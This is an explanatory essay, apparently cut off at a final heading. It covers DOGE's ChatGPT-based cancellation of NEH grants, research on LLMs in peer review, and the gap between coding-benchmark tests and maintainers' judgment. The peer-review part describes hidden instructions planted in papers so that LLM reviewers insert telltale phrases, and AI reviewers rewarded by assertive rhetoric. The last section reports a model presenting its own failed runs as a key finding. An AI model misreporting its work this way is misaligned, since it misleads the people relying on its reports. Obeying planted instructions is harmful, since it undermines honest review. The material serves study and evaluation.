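| Grants from the Biden years that DOGE kept | about 40 |

*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals, which would be 91 per cent. But the societies' brief describes the 1,057 as the combined list, so it includes grants that NEH staff had flagged themselves, and ChatGPT's own rate must have been lower. If Fox gave ChatGPT every grant that staff had marked not applicable, and no others, it flagged about 1,162 − 400 = 762 of them, or roughly two-thirds.

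The brief also says that 97 per cent of active grants had been cancelled by 3 April. McMahon's counts agree, since 1,477 ÷ (1,477 + 40) is 97 per cent. This figure covers grants cancelled for any reason, including those that nobody had connected with DEI.

### An air-conditioning system

The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its ageing heating and air-conditioning system. According to the grant description, new equipment would preserve the museum's collections better, help keep them accessible and use less energy. ChatGPT answered yes, because better preservation fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already begun the work when DOGE cancelled the grant. The museum's director told Rogelberg that it recovered about 70 per cent of the award.

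The description left out most of what an NEH reviewer would want to know, such as the experts' assessments of the proposal. But it made clear that the money was for air conditioning, so the missing information doesn't explain ChatGPT's answer.

The wording of the question is a more likely cause. Almost any museum project relates to DEI "at all" if wider public access counts, and a yes-or-no answer can't show that the connection is slight, whereas NEH staff could choose "low". The prompt also asked for the verdict first, which encouraged an explanation that justified it.

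ChatGPT flagged only two of the 11 air-conditioning projects it reviewed. One was at the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, which had mentioned climate change. All 11 museums wanted similar equipment, so the flags probably depended on how each applicant had described the benefits. An applicant who had added a line about access to please one administration could lose the grant under the next because of that line.

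Two grants involving veterans suggest that ethnicity also affected ChatGPT's answers. The answer was yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that it would recognise their contributions. The answer was no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, on the grounds that it "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity.

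McMahon lists stranger cases in which ChatGPT flagged recordings of Boston Pops concerts, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, a museum of ornamental metalwork, and a whaling museum whose new exhibit was to be "inclusive". She suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question that the officials wanted reasons to cancel. Someone could test this guess by running the same descriptions with a differently worded question.

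The staff ratings are more useful than a judge's most absurd examples for estimating how often ChatGPT went wrong, because they come close to reference judgments. Staff had marked these grants not applicable, and on the estimate above ChatGPT disagreed about two-thirds of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because staff had looked for grants that promoted DEI, whereas Fox asked ChatGPT whether grants related to DEI at all.

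### How the method came to light

The termination letters mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a museum director could not have learned from them that a chatbot had classified the museum's project. One version said that the NEH was moving its funds "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda".

The scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and several individual grantees sued in May 2025. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, but none explained how the grants had been selected for termination. In December McMahon ordered it to produce the rest. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which, together with the officials' testimony, revealed the keyword lists and the use of ChatGPT. When McDonald saw some of the rationales during his testimony, he agreed that they made no sense. He said the rationale for a project to digitise old medical books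 with movable flaps "mischaracterizes the grant".

### The government's defence and the ruling

The government did not deny that it had cancelled grants for their perceived link to DEI. It argued that a new administration may reconsider what it funds, and that the state need not subsidise every kind of speech. It also said that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In response to the discrimination claim, it denied having classified grants by race, sex or other protected characteristics, and suggested that any judgment about viewpoints came from ChatGPT.

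McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. She could hear the claims because they rested on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, not on the terms of the grants. She accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future awards. But in earlier cases that let the government refuse funding, Congress had set the limits. Congress had never barred the NEH from funding work on these subjects, and had asked it to support some of them.

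She dismissed the argument about ChatGPT, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and said its classifications became the government's own once officials adopted them. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and used the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

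Under the First Amendment, the government may not cancel a grant because it thinks the work expresses a view it dislikes, even if it has misread the work, so this reasoning doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate. McMahon also found that the terminations violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to end NEH grants. McDonald claimed that he had made the final decision, but in an email he had called it DOGE's decision.

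The ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The government also may not reallocate the money, according to a law firm's summary, Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the government must withdraw its termination letters but does not have to pay immediately.

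In August 2025, long before this ruling, the American Council of Learned Societies appealed an earlier order that had dismissed some of its claims, and in September the appeals court declined to speed up the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### What ChatGPT changed

Officials made DEI a reason to cancel grants before anyone used ChatGPT on the grants. NEH staff were already rating them on DEI, and Fox's keywords show what he was looking for.

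In two of the most disturbing cases, ChatGPT's answer matched Fox's own view, and he would probably have flagged the films without its help. One was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox testified that the flag was correct because the film was "focused on a singular race". He also defended the flag on a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust, citing the film's focus on Jewish culture and women's voices.

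In the air conditioning and metalwork museum cases, by contrast, the model widened the criterion beyond what the officials themselves said they meant. This is the closest the episode comes to criterion drift. When asked how he identified a minority, Fox described a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender", which would not normally include air conditioning. His keyword search would probably have missed it too. The mistakes were easy to see, and McDonald had asked DOGE to correct them before the letters went out, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

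The short descriptions also kept scholarly quality out of the review, because they held no record of what the expert reviewers had thought. Any tool that leaves out an input has this effect, but here the officials had chosen to work from the spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh testified that they read the same descriptions themselves to decide which grants to flag. At two minutes each, one person could have read all 1,162 in about 39 hours, roughly a working week, and that review would also have ignored merit.

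ChatGPT's answer also made little difference to whether a grant was cancelled. A yes meant cancellation, since Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list to keep. But DOGE cancelled about 90 per cent of the grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, keeping only about 40 of roughly 400.

DOGE presumed that awards from the Biden years were wasteful unless they suited the new administration, and McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". The grants it kept were largely for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Most of the nine air-conditioning projects that ChatGPT did not flag were probably cancelled anyway.

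ChatGPT gave DOGE a written reason for every grant it flagged. McMahon quoted many of those reasons in her ruling as evidence that the government had discriminated.

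## AI assistance in scientific peer review

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. They usually ask these reviewers to assess four criteria: soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the claims), clarity (whether a reader can follow the paper), significance (whether the result matters to other people), and originality (what the work adds to earlier research). ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest AI conferences, ask about all four, according to *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

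The officials who cancelled the humanities grants introduced a new criterion, whereas the AI conferences have kept their existing criteria but struggle with the volume of submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another large AI conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Many overworked reviewers now get help from an LLM.

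A reviewer can check much of a paper's soundness by reading it closely, but judging its originality also requires knowing what other people have published, most of which isn't in the paper. If an LLM judges soundness better than originality, acceptance decisions could come to depend more on soundness even though the instructions to reviewers stay the same.

### Shares of attention

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, measured how much of a review goes to each criterion:

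1. They took 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. For each one, an LLM extracted the strengths and weaknesses from the meta-review, in which a senior researcher explains the decision, and added details from the individual reviews.
2. They had eight LLMs review the same papers.
3. Another LLM gave each strength and weakness two labels. The "target" is the part of the paper under discussion, such as the method, the experiments or the treatment of prior research. The "aspect" is the criterion: validity, novelty, clarity, impact or none in particular.
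4. For each label, they divided the number of points that carried it by the total number of points, separately for strengths and weaknesses.

The LLM's aspect labels were fairly reliable. On 327 points that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its labels agreed with theirs at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Both experts and LLMs criticised validity more than anything else, but the experts spread their attention more evenly. The LLMs rarely criticised a paper for lack of novelty, whether they were large or small and whether or not they had special training in reasoning.

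A low share of novelty criticisms can mislead, because the share also depends on how many other criticisms a reviewer makes. If experts make 20 criticisms and 5 concern novelty, the share is 25 per cent. If an LLM makes the same 5 and 35 others, its share is only 12.5 per cent. The LLMs did write more, with 7.9 points per paper against the experts' 5.4, but they also missed the novelty problems that experts had raised. Their agreement with experts about which papers to criticise for novelty was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for validity in general.

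When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on ICLR reviews, it began to criticise novelty about as often as experts did. But its overall agreement with experts on individual papers fell from 0.35 to 0.31, the lowest of any system tested. The model seems to have learned how often reviewers criticise novelty, but not which papers deserve that criticism.

The human comments in the comparison came from meta-reviews, which keep the points that mattered to the decision, while the LLMs listed every point they found. If senior researchers tend to drop small complaints about experiments and keep the serious ones about novelty, novelty would make up a larger share of the experts' comments than it does in ordinary reviews.

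*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using the individual reviews of 1,441 accepted and rejected papers. It found a similar difference. Human reviewers put more emphasis on novelty and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini put more on empirical rigour and technical implementation.

The share of a review that discusses a criterion does not measure how much that criterion influenced the decision. A reviewer can write nine sentences about missing experiments and one saying that somebody published the idea in 2019, then reject the paper because of the earlier publication.

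### Official AI reviews at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the conference AAAI-26 gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review in its main track. The system worked through five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), and could run code and search the web. It then merged its findings into one review and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper.

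Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared beside at least two human ones. It contained no score or recommendation, so people still had to decide how much each point mattered.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the table, a positive number means respondents rated the AI reviews better.

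| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

These averages are hard to compare because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65 per cent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 per cent of those about AI reviews, and they may resent the people who criticised their work. Committee members favoured the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

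The most common complaint in the written comments on the pilot was the AI's poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact. Nearly half of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among respondents, 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their own evaluation of the paper.

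Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers, making 783 altered versions, and checked how often the system detected the errors. They compared the system with an LLM that wrote a review from a single prompt.

| Planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the stage for that criterion | Mentioned in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
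| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

The single prompt did best on correctness and worst on significance, much as Shin and colleagues' results would suggest. A separate stage for significance, with web search, doubled the detection rate. But some of these problems then dropped out when the system merged its findings, which happened for no other criterion. Better tools can evidently narrow the gap between criteria, though a program that has found a problem may still leave it out of the review that people read. (An LLM planted the errors and another judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern.)

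### AI systems that beat people on novelty

Some AI reviewers devote more of their reviews to novelty than human reviewers do. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviewers with five AI reviewing systems on 1,000 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Novelty took up 13 per cent of the human reviews and between 11 and 23 per cent of the AI ones.

They also scored how well the literature supported what each review said about novelty. For every such claim, a program searched for earlier papers, and an LLM judged from their titles and abstracts whether they contradicted the claim (−2) or fully supported it (+2). Phan and colleagues averaged the results and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1:

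novelty score = (average support + 2) ÷ 4

On a rescaled measure of average support, the AI systems SEA and TreeReview scored 0.833 and 0.811, compared with 0.787 for people. SEA's lead over people (1.33 to 1.15 before rescaling) is small, since scores within each group typically varied by about 0.2 on the rescaled measure.

Reviewers can score well by making only claims that are easy to support. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not establish whether a paper is novel. It also relies on an LLM, and scores from such measures can depend on a review's wording as well as its content.

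SEA called the work novel in 79 per cent of its claims about novelty, compared with 59 per cent for human reviewers. This may reconcile PRISM's results with those of Shin and colleagues, whose LLMs neglected novelty specifically when criticising papers. A system can discuss novelty often, with good references, and still rarely tell authors that their idea is old. But DeepReview, another of the five AI reviewers, judged the work not novel in a third of its claims and novel in only 39 per cent.

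### How confident wording affects AI reviewers

An AI reviewer that tends to agree with authors might reward them for sounding original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Two LLMs rewrote each paper with instructions to preserve its methods, results and scientific meaning. One version claimed novelty more assertively and another more cautiously. Other pairs varied the emphasis on favourable evidence, the breadth of the claims, the prominence of the contributions, the formality of the technical language, or the complexity of the vocabulary and sentences. Five LLMs then reviewed all 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals and some rewrites that combined several changes.

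Assertive claims of novelty raised the overall score by an average of 0.19 points, and cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Emphasising the favourable evidence raised it by 0.29, and playing it down lowered it by 0.30. Fancier or plainer vocabulary made almost no difference.

An AI reviewer may give too little weight to a paper's actual novelty and too much to its claims of novelty. Personnel psychologists would call a job measure with these faults both deficient, because it misses part of what it should measure, and contaminated, because it reflects something it shouldn't.

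The experiment doesn't prove this, because the rewriting programs could change captions, tables and how results were presented. Automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code. A version that claims less may also deserve a slightly lower score. Li and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, and human reviewers may well be misled by confident wording too.

The effect also depended heavily on which models did the reviewing and the rewriting. With one set of rewrites, Claude Sonnet 5 marked down the more cautious or plainer versions by an average of 0.36 points across all six kinds of change, while the scores GPT-5.5 gave hardly moved, so authors can't count on a single trick. When Claude Opus 4.8 applied all six changes in the flattering direction at once, scores rose substantially, but they barely changed when GPT-5.5 did the same.

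### Reviews written with AI help

Most reviewers who use an LLM keep some control over the review, so their reviews may not share the faults of AI reviewers. Wu and colleagues looked for changes in 188,198 real reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS conferences between 2016 and 2025. They used one program to label sentences by topic, such as originality, soundness, clarity or a summary of the paper, and another to identify reviews that an LLM had probably helped to write. The second program flagged 9,775 reviews from the latest two years of ICLR and 5,884 from the latest two years of NeurIPS, or about 15 and 18 per cent of the reviews in those years, respectively.

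At ICLR, the flagged reviews mentioned originality and clarity considerably less than the comparison reviews did, and spent more space on summary. At NeurIPS, the two groups differed little. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because their NeurIPS data came mostly from accepted papers. That would make sense if reviewers with AI help mainly stop complaining about a lack of originality, since accepted papers attract fewer such complaints to begin with.

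The comparison reviews came from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they differ from the flagged reviews in papers, reviewers and workload as well as in AI use. An overloaded reviewer might skip the search for earlier work whether or not an LLM was available.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the topics mentioned in flagged reviews correlated with scores. The correlations were tiny. For originality they were 0.01 at ICLR and 0.02 at NeurIPS, and no other correlation exceeded 0.06 in either direction. They find this encouraging because it suggests to them that reviewers use LLMs for writing and organising rather than for deciding.

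The correlations can't support that conclusion. They are based on how often a review mentions originality, whether as praise or as criticism. If one reviewer raises a score because the idea is new and another lowers one because it is old, the two mentions cancel out in the correlation, even though both scores depended on originality. The analysis also covers only flagged reviews, so it can't show whether the link was stronger without AI help.

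### Identifying AI help from the text

Wu and colleagues adapted a method that estimates what share of a large collection of reviews an LLM wrote or heavily altered. It chooses the share, α, that makes this sum as large as possible:

L(α) = Σ log((1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of a piece of text x if a scientist wrote it, and Q(x) is its probability if an LLM did. The sum covers all the text in the collection. The method's average error is under 5 percentage points when it estimates the share for a whole collection. Sorting individual reviews is harder, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain about any of them.

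The researchers first excluded reviews that contained no words from a list of those common in LLM-written text. This step removes some AI-assisted reviews whose writers edited out those words. Longer reviews are also more likely to include a listed word, which may partly explain why flagged reviews were longer.

Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not show whether the reviewer or the AI made the judgment. It would flag a review whose author reached a verdict alone and asked ChatGPT to improve the English, but miss one whose author asked ChatGPT for the verdict and wrote it up personally. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified AI-polished human reviews as AI-written. Such errors probably make any real difference between human and AI criteria look smaller.

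### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules on LLM use, so Kim and colleagues did not have to sort reviews by their wording. One rule banned LLMs entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own writing, but prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique". This included asking an LLM for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline, questions for the authors or a full review.

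The conference randomly assigned 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either rule to the full ban. It accepted 27.0 per cent of these papers and 26.5 per cent of the rest. On a scale of 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive rule. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7 per cent longer.

A second comparison used 940 papers that each had at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each rule. The average difference in score was 0.002 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

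This is much better evidence about scores than earlier comparisons between reviews that looked AI-assisted and reviews that did not. One such analysis of ICLR reviews, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that AI-assisted reviewers scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher. That may be because lenient reviewers are more likely to use LLMs, or because some reviewers let the LLM write the whole review, which both ICML rules prohibited.

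In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the full ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one prohibited use. About 24 per cent had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16 per cent to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15 per cent to identify strengths or weaknesses. They often blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. One reviewer said they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

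Estimates of how many broke the full ban vary widely with the method:

| Method | Result under the full ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the paper, which made an LLM insert two telltale phrases | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram, a commercial detector, on reviewers randomly assigned to the ban | About 52% of reviews at least partly AI-written |

The hidden instructions almost never flag an innocent reviewer, but they detect only reviewers who upload the file and keep both phrases in the review. The conference used them to identify 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and had papers of their own under review, and it rejected 497 of their submissions.

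The experiment's estimate of how LLM use affects scores depends on how much the permissive rule increased that use. In the survey, 91.5 per cent of reviewers under the permissive rule reported using an LLM, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. Pangram found AI writing in about 65 per cent of reviews by people randomly assigned to the permissive rule, only 13 percentage points more than under the ban. If the rule affected scores only by changing who used an LLM, the effect of use is the effect of the rule divided by that difference. At the top of the confidence interval, LLM use would raise scores by about 0.1 points using the survey's figure (0.071 ÷ 0.69), or by more than half a point using Pangram's (0.071 ÷ 0.13). The survey is probably the better measure of overall use, because Pangram can't detect uses that leave no trace in the review, such as reading an LLM's summary of a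 paper.

Permitted AI help could still change a reviewer's criteria. A reviewer who asks an AI tool only to explain the paper has not delegated any judgment. But if the explanation covers the method in detail and earlier work only briefly, the method will be more prominent in the reviewer's mind when they judge the paper.

### Equal averages and changed weights

Reviewers with and without an LLM can give nearly identical average scores even if they weight the criteria differently. For example, reviewers without an LLM might give originality a weight of 0.6 and soundness 0.4, and using one might reverse those weights.

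| Paper | Originality | Soundness | Score without an LLM | Score with an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If the conference accepts papers that score above 6.5, then without an LLM it accepts C, the original paper, and with one it accepts D, the sound paper. The average score, the range of scores and the acceptance rate are the same in both cases. Comparing reviews of the same paper, as Kim and colleagues did with their 940, doesn't reveal the change if the results are then averaged. C loses 0.6 points and D gains 0.6, so the average difference is zero.

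When weight shifts between originality and soundness, the average score changes by the change in originality's weight multiplied by the difference between the papers' average originality and average soundness. If submissions are typically sounder than they are original, a shift towards soundness would raise the average score, and the ICML experiment would probably have detected a large shift. If submissions are about equally sound and original, the average would barely change, so the experiment would have missed even a complete reversal of the weights.

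Kim and colleagues could still settle the matter using the 940 papers. They could ask experts who had not seen the reviews to rate each paper's originality, then check whether the most original papers did worse with reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM.

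## Software tests as the measure of AI coding ability

Shared software projects have their own form of peer review. When someone submits a change to the program, the project's maintainers (the developers responsible for its code) read it and decide whether to accept it. The benchmarks that AI companies use to measure coding ability replace the maintainers with an automated grader, which runs the changed program through a set of tests. An LLM might lead a peer reviewer to give originality less weight, but a quality that no test checks has no effect on an automated grade.

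### How a benchmark scores a change

OpenAI published the best-known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in the language Python, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress. Each task comes from an "issue", a bug report or request that a human developer has since dealt with. Scoring works like this:

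1. An AI agent, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code, gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the human fix.
2. The agent edits the code. The set of edits is called a patch.
3. The grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some come from the human fix and check the new behaviour, and others check that the rest of the program still works.
4. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

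A test compares what a program does with what it should do. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, included a task in its August 2025 study *Research Update* to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The human developer had written 26 tests for it, including one that checks that extracting from position 0 to position 3 of "hello" gives "hel". Such tests show whether the function works on those inputs, but not whether the documentation explains it or whether another developer could follow the code. Maintainers care about both because they have to look after the code for years.

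Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for the quality of a change. SWE-bench Verified was never presented as more than that, so the criterion changes only when people take a score of 60 per cent to mean that a model can handle 60 per cent of real issues. That interpretation can affect important decisions, because OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether a model is safe to deploy.

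### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026 METR published a direct comparison of the tests with maintainers' judgment. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models (four versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5) without being told who or what had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

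They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted in the past. This time they accepted only 68 per cent of them. Code review is partly a matter of taste, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. METR treated 68 per cent as the rate that fully acceptable work would get under these conditions, and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68

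A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of patches passed the tests and about 23% were accepted before the adjustment (t − m = 34.9 and t − m/0.68 = 24.2, where t is the percentage that passed and m the percentage accepted).

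| Source of patches | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI models, average | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

Maintainers rejected about three in five of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The adjusted figure is about two in five, and METR summarizes the result as "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and never accept a bad patch. It also depends on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could easily be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent. METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty. Over that range the gap would be about 16 to 30 points, so sampling error in the baseline is very unlikely to account for the whole gap.

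Some features of the study favoured the AI patches. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. But a maintainer might have recognised an old human patch and approved it with little scrutiny, which would raise the baseline and make the AI models look worse.

METR also calculated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, it was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks take a similar length of time. But a forecast of AI progress would start from a much lower figure if it used the maintainers' decisions instead of test scores.

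### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures were of core functionality, where the patch did not properly fix the issue.

The tests do not measure code quality at all. They are meant to measure core functionality, so the rejections over core functionality show that they are also an incomplete check of whether the program works. Adding a style checker to the grader would help it assess code quality but would not help it detect programs that don't work.

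The mix of objections changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work properly. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed with Claude 4 Opus and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which a test score would largely not reflect. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

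The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, whose strictness may explain part of the difference.

In the August 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks that had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average, drawn from two large projects. The agent passed all the developers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

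All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other quality problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. Except for faults in core functionality, these problems were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, though four passing patches are too few to establish much.

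This result looks harsher than the later one partly because METR counted missing tests as a fault. The changes were also much larger, averaging over 500 lines in the human versions, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 sample.

The passing patches still had some value. METR guessed that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish one, a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. The guess is very rough and came from METR's reviewers, not the original developers.

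### Feedback and newer models

The agents in both studies had one attempt at each task. Human developers usually get comments and revise their work, and the 47 human patches were the versions accepted after this process. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

That is a good reason not to use the 24-point gap to measure how far AI falls short of human developers, but it is a weaker defence of the grader. An agent that would tidy its code when asked gets the same score whether or not it has done so, because tidiness isn't part of the score.

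The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since. The study doesn't establish whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing or shrinking. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance across all the models, but when METR kept only those that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Companies now compete on quality. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises "cleaner code style".

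### Tests that fail correct work

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. A developer who fixes an issue writes tests for that particular fix. These tests may require details that aren't in the issue, such as the exact name of a new function, so a correct solution that differs in those details fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that would fail a correct solution. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so a good part of the remaining tasks may have been beyond any model that relied on the issue text alone.

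METR had found much less evidence of tests failing good patches. Its maintainers looked at 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one of the issues. Both findings can be true, because patches that fail an unfair test may be bad anyway, and a patch that works may still be too untidy to accept. METR also did not pick the 31 patches at random, and if they understate how often the tests fail good patches, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

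OpenAI also found that models had probably seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher made the final judgment and found 200 broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation.

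The faults made some tasks too hard and others too easy. Some tests demanded unstated details, and some instructions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main one in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. The cheaper AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1 per cent, so it was worse at finding tests that were too easy.

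A model that scores 80 per cent when 30 per cent of the tasks are broken must have passed at least 10 broken tasks in every 100. It may have passed them by submitting incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch, guessing details the task descriptions left out, or reproducing the original solutions from its training data.

As with average scores in peer review, these errors can cancel out in the total. If the tests wrongly pass 15 patches in 100 and wrongly fail another 15, the overall score is correct, but a model that writes incomplete fixes in the expected style can still outscore one that writes complete fixes in a different style.

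### Grading other work by hand

More recently, Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning an experiment or drafting a short article. Staff grade the results by hand against the rubric they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65 per cent means the output met 65 per cent of the rubric's points. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the output scored 100 per cent.

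*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so an employer choosing between them by the index would have seen no reason to prefer either.

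In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A simple automatic test that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced results would have missed this mistake.

However, the 17 points are not a clean measure of what automated grading leaves out. An index can hide differences between fields even if every benchmark in it is sound. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared the previous versions and found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind on software engineering. Those two models tied at 65 per cent when Epoch graded them by hand in October, but that round had only 11 tasks, so one or two very good or bad results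 could noticeably move an average.

### Tests as training rewards

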